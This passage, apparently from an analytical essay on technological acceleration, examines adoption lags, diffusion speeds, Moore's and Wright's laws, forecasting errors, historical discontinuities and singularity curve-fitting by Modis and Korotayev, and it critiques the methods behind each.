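where v is the year of invention and D the adoption lag, the years until the technology reaches the country. A larger D moves the whole curve to the right. A larger a moves it up, and the researchers use this height to measure intensity of use, meaning how heavily a country uses a technology once it has it.

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) infer D from the bend in the curve rather than from the historical record. The last term makes use grow by c/(t − v − D) a year, which is large just after a technology arrives and then shrinks. If growth is still slowing sharply, the technology must have arrived recently. The method needs data from the early, curved phase, and they chose technologies with that in mind. They accept that another influence that changes over time could bend the curve in the same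 way and bias the lags, and they do not rule this out.

### Shorter lags, unequal use

The average lag for the 25 technologies in the 2014 chapter is 44 years. It ranges from 121 years for steam and motor ships, which the researchers date to 1788, to 7 years for the internet. Lags are about 1.1 percent shorter for each year later a technology was invented. The decline is steeper outside the West, so poor countries have been catching up in how soon they get new technologies.

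Countries outside the West have not caught up in how much they use each technology. Uruguay generated as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States had in 1949. Average intensity of use in the chapter is 54 percent of the Western level, and outside the West it is lower for newer technologies than for older ones. The 2018 study attributes a significant part of the widening income gap between rich and poor countries in the nineteenth century to differences in when technologies arrived, and the widening in the twentieth century to differences in how intensively they were used.

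Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extend this work in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, written for the World Intellectual Property Organization. They cover 31 technologies in 139 countries and add electric cars, solar and wind power, and three generations of mobile network. They report that the lag fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000, but that developing economies still use technologies 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones.

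The second of those lags, 15 years, does not match their table. The table's only technologies from after 2000 are the 3G and 4G mobile networks, with average lags of 7 and 2 years. Fifteen years is closer to the average for everything in the table invented since 1950, which is about 17.

For mobile networks, they find that the gap in intensity has closed or reversed, with developing economies at 110 percent of the advanced level for 2G and 135 percent for 4G. But they measure these networks by the number of people within reach of a signal, which cannot exceed the population. Rich countries reach that limit first, so some convergence is inevitable. Measuring calls or data per person might show a gap like the one for electricity.

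### The lag that a recent invention can show

A technology from 2009 cannot yet have an adoption lag of thirty years. Its average lag includes only the countries that adopted it quickly, because those that will adopt it late are not yet in the data. Statisticians call this truncation, and it can make lags appear to shrink over time even if they have not.

Suppose that adoption lags had not changed since the nineteenth century, and that for every technology, countries' lags were spread evenly between 0 and 100 years. The table shows the average lag a researcher would find in 2023, when the newest data in the WIPO study end, next to the averages the study reports.

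| Technology and date of invention used | Longest lag visible by 2023 | Average visible if nothing had changed | Average in the WIPO study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 1882 | 141 years | 50 | 49 |
| Solar power, 1954 | 69 years | 35 | 56 |
| Electric cars, 1973 | 50 years | 25 | 37 |
| 2G, 1991 | 32 years | 16 | 8 |
| 3G, 2001 | 22 years | 11 | 7 |
| 4G, 2009 | 14 years | 7 | 2 |

A constant process would therefore produce a fall from 50 years to 7. Fink and colleagues do not discuss this problem. They urge caution about their newest results for advanced economies, but only because these rest on 12 estimates. The robustness checks in the 2014 chapter cover other assumptions, about whether countries share the same curvature and how demand responds to income.

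The fastest decline in adoption lags in the WIPO study is nearly worthless as evidence because the data are truncated. The study reports that lags shrink by 5.7 percent a year for technologies invented after 1990, six times the earlier rate. Those technologies are 2G, 3G and 4G, and the longest lag the data could record falls from 32 years for 2G to 14 for 4G. The researchers also discarded 153 of the 251 estimates for these technologies as implausible or imprecise. About a tenth of the 4G estimates they kept put adoption at least a year before 4G launched.

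The starting dates differ too. The lags for mobile networks begin at commercial launch, but those for solar power begin with a laboratory cell and those for electric cars with a General Motors prototype. This choice may explain much of the contrast between digital and green technologies, since the lags for solar power and electric cars include years when there was little to buy.

Part of the decline in adoption lags remains after correcting for truncation, which can be done by counting the countries that have not adopted a technology instead of dropping them. The WIPO data include 3G coverage for 87 of the 139 countries. Even if none of the others had 3G by 2023, more than half of the 139 had it within 22 years, so the median lag is at most 22 years, compared with 54 for electricity. This is good evidence that 3G spread sooner, although it could use the sites and customers of an existing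 network, while electricity had to start from nothing.

Another way to limit the effect of truncation is to look only at technologies old enough to have reached most places. In the 2014 chapter, the average lag is about 120 years for the two technologies from before 1800, 60 for the five from 1825 to 1855, 46 for the five from 1876 to 1892, and 40 for the six from 1903 to 1924. Even the youngest of these had about eighty years to spread, so lags did fall before truncation could have much effect. But between the 1825–1855 group and the 1903–1924 group they fell by only about 0.55 percent a year, half the rate for all 25 technologies. Lags also fell fastest at the beginning, whereas one would expect the fall to speed up on the way to a singularity.

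Whether lags eventually reach zero also depends on how researchers model the trend. Comin and Hobijn earlier described a linear decline, with lags four years shorter for each decade of later invention, which must eventually reach zero. The later studies use a percentage decline, which never does. Even with no lag, every country would receive a new technology at once, but new technologies would not necessarily arrive more often.

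### What sets the speed

The adoption lag ends when a technology arrives, so it doesn't measure how fast the technology then spreads. Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, measured that speed for a broader set of technologies than any earlier study. They fitted a logistic curve to each of 5,990 national series on 130 technologies. They kept a series only if the curve explained at least 95 percent of the variation and had a slope between 0 and 1, which left 1,750. Their results therefore describe technologies that follow an S-curve, and leave out cases like the many in Comin's data that a logistic curve did not fit.

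The median technology took 27.5 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling. Small, cheap, simple, standardised and short-lived technologies spread faster, as did those that use little material for their price. By category, the median slopes imply about 55 years for infrastructure, 34 for household appliances and 17 for digital technologies. Individual energy supply technologies also took about 17 years, but Grübler estimates that the worldwide shift to less carbon-intensive energy takes about three centuries.

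The country mattered less than the technology. Speed rose slightly with state capacity, which explained only 2 percent of the variation. No combination of characteristics explained more than 32 percent. Similarly, in the WIPO study, the identity of the technology alone accounts for 58 percent of the variation in adoption lags, and the identity of the country for 28 percent.

Newer technologies spread faster. The median duration was 44 years for the earliest technology in the data, from 1743, and 7.2 years for the latest, from 2011. This conflicts with Grübler's view that individual technologies spread no faster than before. He could reply that recent inventions spread faster because they are more often small and cheap. Greene and colleagues tested for this by holding size, material use and lifetime constant one at a time, though not all at once, and the effect of the launch year remained.

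They also checked whether the trend came from the shorter records of newer technologies, and it held when they controlled for the number of data points in each series. This control is useful but does not fully rule out the problem, because a thirty-year series can cover a whole diffusion or only its first half. If it covers only the first half, the fitted ceiling may be too low and the speed too high. The researchers also warn that records of older technologies may favour the complex and fundamental ones. Their filter has the opposite effect, since it removes any technology that took less than about four and a half years. The speed-up is probably real, but smaller than a fall from 44 years to seven.

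### Before the launch

All these measures omit technologies not yet on the market. In *Das technologische Patt* (1975), the economist Gerhard Mensch studied the gap between invention, the first demonstration that something works, and innovation, its first commercial use. According to Grübler, this gap was typically 15 to 40 years for several hundred major innovations over two centuries. For nuclear power it was about 16 years, from the controlled chain reaction Enrico Fermi's team achieved in 1942 to 1958, when the Shippingport plant began to sell electricity.

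A range that covers two centuries cannot show a trend. It also leaves out inventions that never reached the market, which Grübler thinks are the great majority. American inventors took out more than a thousand patents on devices to stop steam locomotives from throwing sparks, but none worked, and the problem ended only with diesel and electric engines. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae found that consumer durables with a long incubation also sold slowly at first. If the same holds for industrial technologies, the waits before and after launch are linked, and a shorter incubation would also speed up early adoption.

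An invention may also appear long after it became possible. In 2026 Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, asked the AI model Claude to estimate how long 166 inventions took to appear once the technologies they required existed. He did not research each case himself. In the passage that (Roughly) Daily reprints, Potter finds that the gap was not particularly large for most of them. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) likewise concludes that most inventions could not have come earlier, and adds that supposedly late ideas often turn out to have lacked some precursor.

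Historians need to check these estimates. A language model learns about an invention from accounts written afterwards. Those accounts present the steps that led to the invention as necessary, which would make the gaps look short. If Potter is still right, there is little delay left to remove at this stage, and new inventions come about as fast as their precursors do. Some precursors are useful only once they are cheap and common, so slow diffusion of one technology can postpone the invention of the next.

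### From adoption to productivity

A technology can be widespread for years before it makes an economy more productive. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in 2004 that steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830 and had its largest effect after 1850, about eighty years after James Watt's 1769 patent. Electric power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factory productivity did not surge until the 1920s. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Blekhman recounts in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that the gains from computers arrived in the late 1990s.

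Paul David explained the delay for electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. The large gains came when they gave every machine its own motor, which let them build single-story factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. This required new buildings and management practices, and few owners would scrap a working factory to make these changes.

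Counted in this way, the delays seem to shrink, from eighty years for steam to forty for electricity and about 25 for computing if we count from Intel's first microprocessor in 1971. Counted from the first commercial computers in the early 1950s, the delay for computing was more than forty years, as long as for electricity. In *General Purpose Technologies* (2005), Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau, whose chart Neumann used, date both technologies by the same rule, starting each era when the technology had reached about 1 percent of use in the typical industry. That gives 1894 for electricity and 1971 for information technology. From those dates, both took about 25 years to raise productivity.

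Jovanovic and Rousseau also found that electricity spread more evenly across industries than computing did, although the price of computing fell much faster. Cheap equipment was evidently not enough to make firms reorganise sooner.

### Which intervals have shortened

The evidence of shortening is strongest for the adoption lag, which fell even among technologies too old for truncation to matter much. The climb from 10 to 90 percent has probably shortened too, mainly for small and standardised products. Grübler's series show no sign of this for large infrastructure, but each network was also far larger than the last. Nobody has shown a lasting change in the gap between invention and first sale. Higher productivity took about as long to follow computing as it did electricity when both are dated by the same rule.

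The stages in which people buy or import a working technology have become shorter, but those in which they develop it, build a network around it or reorganise their work to use it have not. If this pattern continues, faster adoption will shorten the total time less and less, because the slower stages will make up a growing share of it.

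## How steadily single technologies improve

Technologies keep improving long after they reach the market. Engineers measure this improvement by speed, efficiency or cost per unit, and ratios such as calculations per second per dollar let them compare machines that work in different ways. When they track long periods, they usually include only devices that outperformed all earlier ones. Vinge and Kurzweil both based their forecasts on records of this kind for computers, so it matters how steady the improvement is and what sustains it.

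### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a given area of chip would double every year. He changed this to every two years in 1975. Researchers have since extended the name "Moore's law" to any technology whose cost per unit, c, falls by a constant percentage a year:

c = c0·exp(−m·t)

Wright's law is older and comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of the cost of building aeroplanes. It ties cost to x, the total number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

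c = c1·x^(−w)

Under Wright's law, every doubling of cumulative production x cuts the unit cost by the same fraction, 1 − 2^(−w), where w is the technology's learning exponent. Economists often explain this as learning by doing. If an industry stops producing, its costs stop falling under Wright's law but keep falling over time under Moore's law.

Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart because output usually grows exponentially too. If output x starts at 1 and grows at the rate g, then t = ln(x)/g, and putting this into Moore's law gives Wright's law with w = m/g. Sahal pointed this out in 1979. Solar panels, for example, have become about 10 percent cheaper each year, and *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) puts the doubling time of solar panel production at roughly three years. That makes g about 0.23 and w about 0.43,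 so each doubling of output cuts the cost by 26 percent. If output began to double every 18 months, costs would fall twice as fast under Wright's law but no faster under Moore's.

### Lienhard's fourteen technologies

The mechanical engineer Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, asked whether rates of improvement had themselves changed over the centuries. He supposed that engineers and the public come to expect a certain improvement in a device within one working life, which he took to be 30 years. If its quality Q improves n-fold in that time, then

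Q = Q0·n^((t − t0)/30)

Lienhard estimated n for 14 technologies. The table gives nine of them, with the doubling times that follow from his estimates.

| Technology and measure | Years covered | Improvement per 30 years | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clocks, accuracy | 1400–1920 | 1.95-fold | 31 |
| Steam power, thermal efficiency | 1742–1850 | 2.5-fold | 23 |
| Land transport, speed | 1803–1965 | 1.86-fold | 34 |
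| Refrigeration, coldness | 1860–1936 | 21.5-fold | 7 |
| Light bulbs, light per watt | 1880–1960 | 6.4-fold | 11 |
| Air transport, speed | 1884–1967 | 10-fold | 9 |
| Particle accelerators, energy | 1930–1960 | 100,000-fold | 1.8 |
| Computers, speed of addition | 1945–1970 | trillion-fold | 0.75 |
| Integrated circuits, components | 1959–1976 | 2-billion-fold | 1 |

Lienhard concluded that a technology improves at the same rate throughout its life. The speed of land vehicles rose from 17 miles an hour in 1803 to 614 in 1965, and it kept improving at the same rate after aircraft had overtaken them. But newer technologies improved faster from the start. Technologies that began before about 1832 took around 40 years to improve by a factor of e, or about 2.7. For technologies that began after that, this time fell by a factor of e for every 36 years later that they began. Lienhard thought that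 technology had begun to "breed more technology", and he linked the change to the rise of research laboratories and professional engineers.

Someone who always switched to the newest technology would see roughly double-exponential improvement. Even this sharp acceleration would not lead to a finite-time singularity, because the time constant shrinks by a fixed percentage per calendar year.

The evidence for the acceleration is weak. By the dates in Lienhard's table, only four of the 14 technologies began before 1832. The rates also depend on the choice of measure. Halving the width of the lines on a chip makes room for four times as many components, so the component count doubles twice as fast as the line width halves. Lienhard's early examples include the steam engine, whose efficiency can never exceed 100 percent, while his late ones include the chip, whose component count has no such ceiling.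 His recent series are also short, with 17 years of data for chips compared with 520 for clocks, and almost any technology looks fast if the record covers only its steepest years.

Solar panels, which are not among Lienhard's examples, fit his trend badly. A technology that began in 1956 should, on his fitted line, improve by a factor of e every 15 months. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives the inflation-adjusted cost of a watt of solar capacity as about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. The cost therefore fell by a factor of e every seven years, the rate Lienhard's line gives for a technology from the 1890s.

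Lienhard's claim that each technology keeps one rate depends on how technologies are divided. He separates aircraft from land vehicles but treats all particle accelerators as one technology. *Big and Small* (2010) describes how each type of accelerator improved exponentially up to a ceiling, after which physicists introduced another type. Only the record across all types kept a steady pace, rising by a factor of ten billion in 60 years. Lienhard also stops counting once he considers a technology "complete", as with the steam engine in 1850, so he leaves out the years in which improvement slowed. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) includes such years. In 11 series, the research group identified by eye 23 periods of progress, lasting 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus.

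### Testing the laws by forecasting

Because a curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, Nagy and colleagues took each past year in turn, fitted several laws to the earlier data alone, and compared the forecasts with what happened next. Their data covered 62 technologies, mainly chemicals, computer hardware and energy, for 10 to 39 years each. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A law that combined the two fitted the past well but made large forecasting errors. Output grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the measured values of w were close to Sahal's m/g. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also finds that Wright's law has only a slight advantage and that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

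Farmer and Lafond added a model of the errors:

ln c(t) = ln c(t − 1) − m + noise

In this model costs fall at the average rate m, but a bad year is never made up later. There is no fixed line to which the technology returns, so forecast errors build up. If a forecaster estimates m from k yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is proportional to

τ + τ²/k

The τ term comes from accumulated noise, and the τ²/k term comes from error in estimating m. When m is estimated from five yearly changes, the typical forecast error is about five times as large ten years ahead as one year ahead, and about nine times as large twenty years ahead.

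Farmer and Lafond checked this against more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies. The errors grew as the formula predicts, once they allowed for good years tending to follow good years. The errors also shrank as the forecasts drew on more past data, up to 16 years, much as they should if rates are constant. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there was some evidence that progress was slower than predicted, whereas acceleration would have made it faster.

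Rates of improvement vary enormously. Costs halved about every ten months for DNA sequencing, every 17 months for transistors, every seven years for solar panels, and about every 35 years for milk. Technologies that improved faster also had noisier costs.

These tests support constant rates, with two reservations. First, Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Second, their series are too short to reveal a slow acceleration. For solar panels they had 33 yearly changes, with noise of about 15 percentage points a year. The average rate in each half of the series is therefore uncertain by nearly 4 points, and a rise from 8 to 12 percent a year would be indistinguishable from chance. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, also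 describes a 2021 comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies, in which costs tended to fall faster than every method had predicted.

Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, found stronger support for Moore's law. Their study, published in a journal in 2016, covers 28 kinds of technology and measures performance as well as cost. Exponential improvement over time fitted all 28 well. A power law fitted fewer than half when they measured effort by the number of patents instead of cumulative output. They suggest that Wright's law suits a single design made in one factory, while Moore's law suits a long succession of designs.

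*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) extended this work to 1,757 fields by inferring improvement rates from patents. According to a summary by the think tank ITIF (2020), the estimates range from 1.9 percent a year for mechanical skin treatment to 288.8 percent for some network software, and more than 60 percent of the fields improve by less than 12.5 percent a year. Computing is therefore a poor guide to how fast technology in general improves.

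### A century of computing

Records that cover a century, however, show that the growth rate can itself rise. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) studied data storage, data transmission and computing speed, along with the cost of each. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. The doubling time became shorter in all six, and the researchers could reject a constant rate of growth.

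They could not tell what kind of acceleration it was, because a hyperbolic curve, a double exponential, and two ordinary exponentials with a sudden change of rate between them all fitted the data well. The two-part exponential scored slightly better than the hyperbola on five of the six measures, but the differences were too small to decide between them. The margins of error on the hyperbola's singularity date were too wide for the date to be useful.

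This result is compatible with the steady rates Farmer and Lafond found, because the long series cover several technologies. Storage, for example, went from punched cards to magnetic tape, then to magnetic and optical disks. Each could improve at a constant rate that was faster than its predecessor's. Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

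Kurzweil makes this succession the centre of his case. He plots the computing power that $1,000 buys, from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to integrated circuits, and finds a curve that bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale. In his account, each technology reaches its limits and is replaced by another that improves faster. The investor Steve Jurvetson, in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), calls Kurzweil's chart perhaps the most important in the technology business. Kurzweil reads the curve as a double exponential and, in the *Singularity is Near Appendix*, attributes the extra acceleration to a network effect.

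The same history also fits a few straight lines. *What Next?*, a paper on research goals for computing, reports that performance for a given price doubled every seven years from 1890 to 1960, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year after that. On this reading, the pace changed twice, and the data give no way to predict when it will change again. *The real cost of sequencing* treats the long exponential trends in computing as the sum of many S-curves, one for each innovation. The sum keeps rising only if engineers have a new technology ready when the old one levels off. On Kurzweil's chart they have done this four times, which is encouraging but is a small number of cases on which to base a law.

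Newer figures do not show the doubling time shrinking further. *Green HPC* (2024) finds that growth in the performance of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers slowed from the second half of 2013. *Measuring Moore's Law* reports that chip prices, including those of memory chips, began falling more slowly. Transistor counts held up better, but they support a constant rate of improvement. According to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to processors from 1970 to 2014, and the counts up to 2018 stayed within the range they forecast. Kurzweil could reply that his account predicts a slowdown between two technologies, but this makes the account difficult to refute until a slowdown has lasted a very long time.

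### Sudden jumps

Smooth curves also don't show when a technology jumps ahead of its trend. AI Impacts looked for such jumps in 38 historical series, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) summarises the results. The group measured each jump by extending the earlier trend and counting the years it would have taken to reach the new level. For example, if a machine achieved in 1900 what the earlier trend would have reached in 2020, the jump counted as 120 years of progress.

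Ten events clearly produced jumps of more than a century of progress, and five more clearly produced jumps of between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 departed from trends that were too noisy or sparse for AI Impacts to be sure. A large, clear jump occurred about once every thousand years in any one series, but these jumps accounted for 14 percent of all progress. These figures probably overstate how common jumps are, because the group chose many of the series in the hope of finding one. Jumps have not obviously become more frequent since 1800, and seven of the nine clear jumps since 1900 came by 1960.

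Some jumps result from steady progress that the record did not yet show. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour, as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, but it could not cross an ocean. Aircraft then improved in both speed and range. The first nonstop transatlantic flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner, so 16 years of aircraft progress appeared in the transatlantic speed record all at once.

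The size of a jump, measured in years of progress at the earlier pace, depends heavily on the shape of the earlier trend. In about a thousand years, explosives went from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. That jump equalled about 5,600 years of progress if the earlier trend was exponential, doubling every 500 years, or three million years if it was linear.

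A sudden advance can look much smaller when measured against a hyperbolic trend. The *Great Eastern*, which the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no full record of the largest ships, so it used the Royal Navy's ships of the line for comparison. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in the size of those warships. But their size had grown more like a hyperbola that would reach infinity in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

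On a hyperbolic trend, almost any size looks unsurprising shortly before the date T when the curve reaches infinity, because it can be only a few years early. Suppose that ship size follows C/(T − t) and that 12 years remain until T. A ship five times the trend size is then only 9.6 years early, and an infinitely large one is 12 years early.

Ships did not become infinitely large by that date. The warship data end at about that point, but Grace's impression is that nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for some forty years. Its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years, and when a rock tore open its hull, no dry dock in the United States could take it. The curve described how fast ships grew while customers wanted larger ones and ports could handle them, but nothing in it indicated that either condition would end.

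Ship size may be an unusually poor quantity to extrapolate. Lienhard excluded size from his study because he doubted that engineers had a strong motive to pursue it for its own sake, and AI Impacts found that series on the size of objects had more than twice as many jumps as the average series. So far, buyers have found uses for more computing power more readily than Victorian shipowners found cargoes for larger ships. The warships are therefore weak evidence about when computing will slow down, but they show that a hyperbola can fit the data until about a decade before the date when it reaches infinity and still fail.

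### The research behind a constant rate

A technology can improve at a constant rate while the work needed to sustain that rate grows rapidly. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb argued this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the percentage improvement in a year divided by the number of researchers working on it. According to a summary of their results on the blog Slate Star Codex, the number of transistors on a chip has grown by a steady 35 percent a year since 1971, but the research now takes 18 times as many people. By this definition, the average researcher is one-eighteenth as productive. The four economists found similar declines in other fields, including crop yields and medicine.

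The arithmetic is the same as Sahal's, with research in place of output. An 18-fold rise in research effort over about 45 years is a doubling about every 11 years. If effort has been growing at that pace for long enough, the total research ever done also doubles about every 11 years. A technology's returns to research are the number of times its level doubles when the total research put into it doubles. Transistor density doubles about five times in 11 years, so its returns to research are about five.

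Suppose that returns stay at five, so each doubling of total research still doubles density five times, but the number of researchers stops growing. The total research done by then equals about 15 years of work at the current level. Doubling that total takes another 15 years, and doubling it again takes 31, so density doubles every three years at first and then every six. Moore's law would slow down even though every researcher worked as hard as before. If research effort grew faster than it has, through more people or machines, density would double faster.

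Slate Star Codex questions the comparison because it sets a percentage increase in transistors against an absolute number of researchers. In absolute numbers, both follow similar exponential curves, and in percentage terms, both grow at steady rates. If productivity is measured as transistors added per researcher, it has risen by a factor of tens of thousands. Even with this definition, the constant percentage growth in transistors has coincided with a growing workforce. Anyone who expects a fixed number of researchers to sustain that growth still has to explain why the industry hired so many more.

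A better reason for caution is that density is only part of what chip researchers produce. *Measuring Moore's Law* notes that smaller components bring valuable improvements besides lower manufacturing cost, and a calculation based on density alone leaves these out. On the other hand, inputs other than people have also grown. *The real cost of sequencing* cites an industry rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, much faster than the number of researchers has grown.

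The work of Magee and his co-authors is harder to reconcile with the argument. In fields where the number of patents did not grow exponentially, performance still did. Singh, Triulzi and Magee infer that over the long run Moore's law doesn't depend on effort. But patents measure research only roughly, and a field can improve by borrowing from others. A laser or a battery may benefit from decades of materials research filed under other patent headings. To separate the effect of time from that of effort, researchers need technologies whose inputs stayed level or fell for long periods. The 62 technologies that Nagy and colleagues assembled include too few in which even output failed to grow exponentially.

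## Lists of turning points in human history

Records of single technologies show how fast each one spreads or improves, but not how often something entirely new appears. Several writers have tried to measure this by listing the great turning points since the beginning of life or even of the universe. They measure the time between successive events, look for a pattern in how the gaps shrink, and extend it into the future.

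The best-known result is "Countdown to Singularity", a chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book. Each point is an event, with its horizontal position showing how long ago it happened and its height showing how long the next event took to arrive. The gaps between events are around a billion years early in the history of life, hundreds of thousands of years among early humans, and decades in the industrial age. Kurzweil printed several versions, including two in which both axes are logarithmic, so each step along an axis is a tenfold change. In those two, the points fall close to a straight line.

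### Modis's milestones

Kurzweil took the data for one version from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who rejects his conclusion. Modis collected 302 events from 15 timelines and sorted them into time buckets that get wider further back in the past (Modis, 2012, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*). He made each cluster of events one "canonical milestone". The 28 milestones include the Big Bang, the first multicellular life, stone tools, writing and the Renaissance. The last three are modern physics with the car and the aeroplane (1900), DNA with the transistor and nuclear energy (1950), and the internet with the human genome (1995).

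Modis acknowledges weaknesses in his data. Only 12 of the 15 timelines were independent. One came without dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. Most covered only the part of history their compilers specialised in.

He then turns the gaps into a measure of "complexity". He assumes that a milestone's importance, I, equals the complexity it adds, ΔC, multiplied by the years until the next milestone, ΔT. If all the milestones are about equally important, then

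ΔC = I/ΔT

With I set to 1, the 1900 milestone adds 1/50, or 0.020, and the 1950 milestone adds 1/45, or 0.022. Complexity in this sense is the reciprocal of the gap, and does not depend on how complicated a cell or a city is.

### Three curves through the same points

Modis fits two curves to these values, plotted against each milestone's number in the list, not its date. In the first, a logistic curve, total complexity reaches half its ceiling around 1990 and grows by less with each milestone after that. In the second, an exponential curve, each milestone adds about 2.1 times as much complexity as the one before, so each gap between milestones is less than half as long as the last. Because the gaps shrink by a fixed percentage per milestone, not per year, the exponential curve leads to a finite-time singularity. He calculates that it would bring a new milestone every six days by 2022 and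 infinite change less than a year later.

The Russian researcher Andrey Korotayev fitted a third curve to Kurzweil's version of the list, which leaves out the Big Bang. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, he divides one by each gap to get y, the number of turning points per year, and finds that

y = 2.054/(2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. Two thousand years before 2029 the equation gives about one turning point per millennium, and two hundred years before, about one per century. The curve accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation in the data. Korotayev points out that Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential, although an exponential in calendar time fits it badly.

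Korotayev's hyperbola is almost the same curve as Modis's exponential. The wait from any milestone to the next is 49 percent of the time remaining until the singularity in Korotayev's hyperbola and 53 percent in Modis's exponential. They appear to be competing models only because Korotayev writes the curve as a function of time in years and Modis writes it as a function of milestone number.

The table lists Modis's forecasts for the next five milestones beside the dates Korotayev's equation gives when run forward from 1995.

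| Milestone | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 | 2012 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 | 2020 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 | 2024 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 | 2027 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 | 2028 |

All five milestone dates predicted by the exponential have passed, as have the first three predicted by the hyperbola. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, says that none of the exponential's five milestones arrived. In 2012 he also wrote that the exponential pattern implied more milestones in 2025 than the three in the whole twentieth century, but that did not happen.

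Modis is judging his own forecast, and recent events are the hardest to rank. He replies that a true milestone should be obvious, since people saw the importance of the internet as it spread and of nuclear energy before it existed. By that standard there is at least one candidate, the AI systems that came into mass use at the end of 2022. Modis himself includes AI in his guess at the 2033 milestone. If historians eventually date the AI milestone to 2022, it will have followed the internet by 27 years. That gap is much longer than the exponential or the hyperbola predicted, but much shorter than the 45 years before the internet, whereas under the logistic the pace should already be slowing. Even a generous judge would struggle to find five events of that rank since 1995, so the exponential forecast has failed whether or not AI counts as a milestone.

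The logistic has not yet been tested, because the first milestone it predicts is in 2033. In the original data, the case for it rests on a single gap. The exponential puts the internet about 29 years after the 1950 milestone, but Modis's list puts it 45 years after. If he had dated the internet to 1983, when its present protocols came into use, the gap would have been 33 years and the exponential would have fitted nearly as well there as elsewhere. The logistic is also symmetric, so future gaps have to lengthen in the way that past gaps shortened, which leads Modis to the odd conclusion that the universe will end in roughly another 15 billion years.

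Modis supports the logistic curve with an argument from physics. When someone stirs cream into coffee, the mixture is simple to describe at the start and at the end, and complicated in between. He expects the complexity of the world to rise and fall in the same way. But a cup of coffee is close to a closed system, while the Earth receives energy from the Sun, and Modis accepts that his milestones describe an open system. Even if complexity must eventually fall, the analogy is no reason to place the peak in the 1990s.

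His other logistic forecasts give reason to be cautious about the ceilings he estimates. In 2012 he wrote that internet use in the United States had reached its limit at 72 percent of the population, with no new growth phase likely for about a decade. More than nine in ten American adults now use the internet.

Korotayev doesn't expect infinite change in 2029 either. He takes the date as a sign that the acceleration must give way to a slowdown, which he thinks has already begun. World population growth likewise began to slow several decades before the date at which a hyperbola would have made the population infinite. Modis and Korotayev both expect a slowdown, but they disagree about which curve fits the past. A hyperbola cannot show when a slowdown will start, so Korotayev's timing rests on the comparison with population, not on the milestones.

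### How firmly the data fix the date

Nearly all the information about the singularity's date comes from the last few events. Moving the date from 2029 to 2059 changes the time between the rise of Greek democracy and the singularity by only about 1 percent, and the time since the origin of life by nothing measurable. Keeping Korotayev's constant of 2.054 and solving for the date from each recent gap separately gives 2106 for the gap after the Renaissance, 2032 for the gap after the Industrial Revolution, 2003 for the gap after 1900 and 2042 for the gap after 1950. The date can therefore be uncertain by decades even when the fit accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation over ten billion years.

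Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, come to a similar view from a model of what might produce the hyperbola. They suppose that new things arise as combinations of existing ones. If M things exist, and larger combinations are less likely to succeed by a factor α for each extra element, the number of successful combinations grows as (1 + α)^M. The rate of new arrivals is then

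dM/dt = ν·exp(β·M), with β = ln(1 + α)

where ν sets the time scale. In this model, the number of arrivals per year works out to 1/(β·(T − t)), a hyperbola like Korotayev's. The mechanism is plausible for inventions, but less so for the rest of the list. Modis's ninth milestone includes the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, which was not a recombination of anything on Earth.

They fitted the model to Modis's list and to another by the physicist Alexander Panov, which has 20 "biospheric revolutions" from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Others have analysed the same lists, and the table compares the resulting dates.

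| Method | Modis's list | Panov's list |
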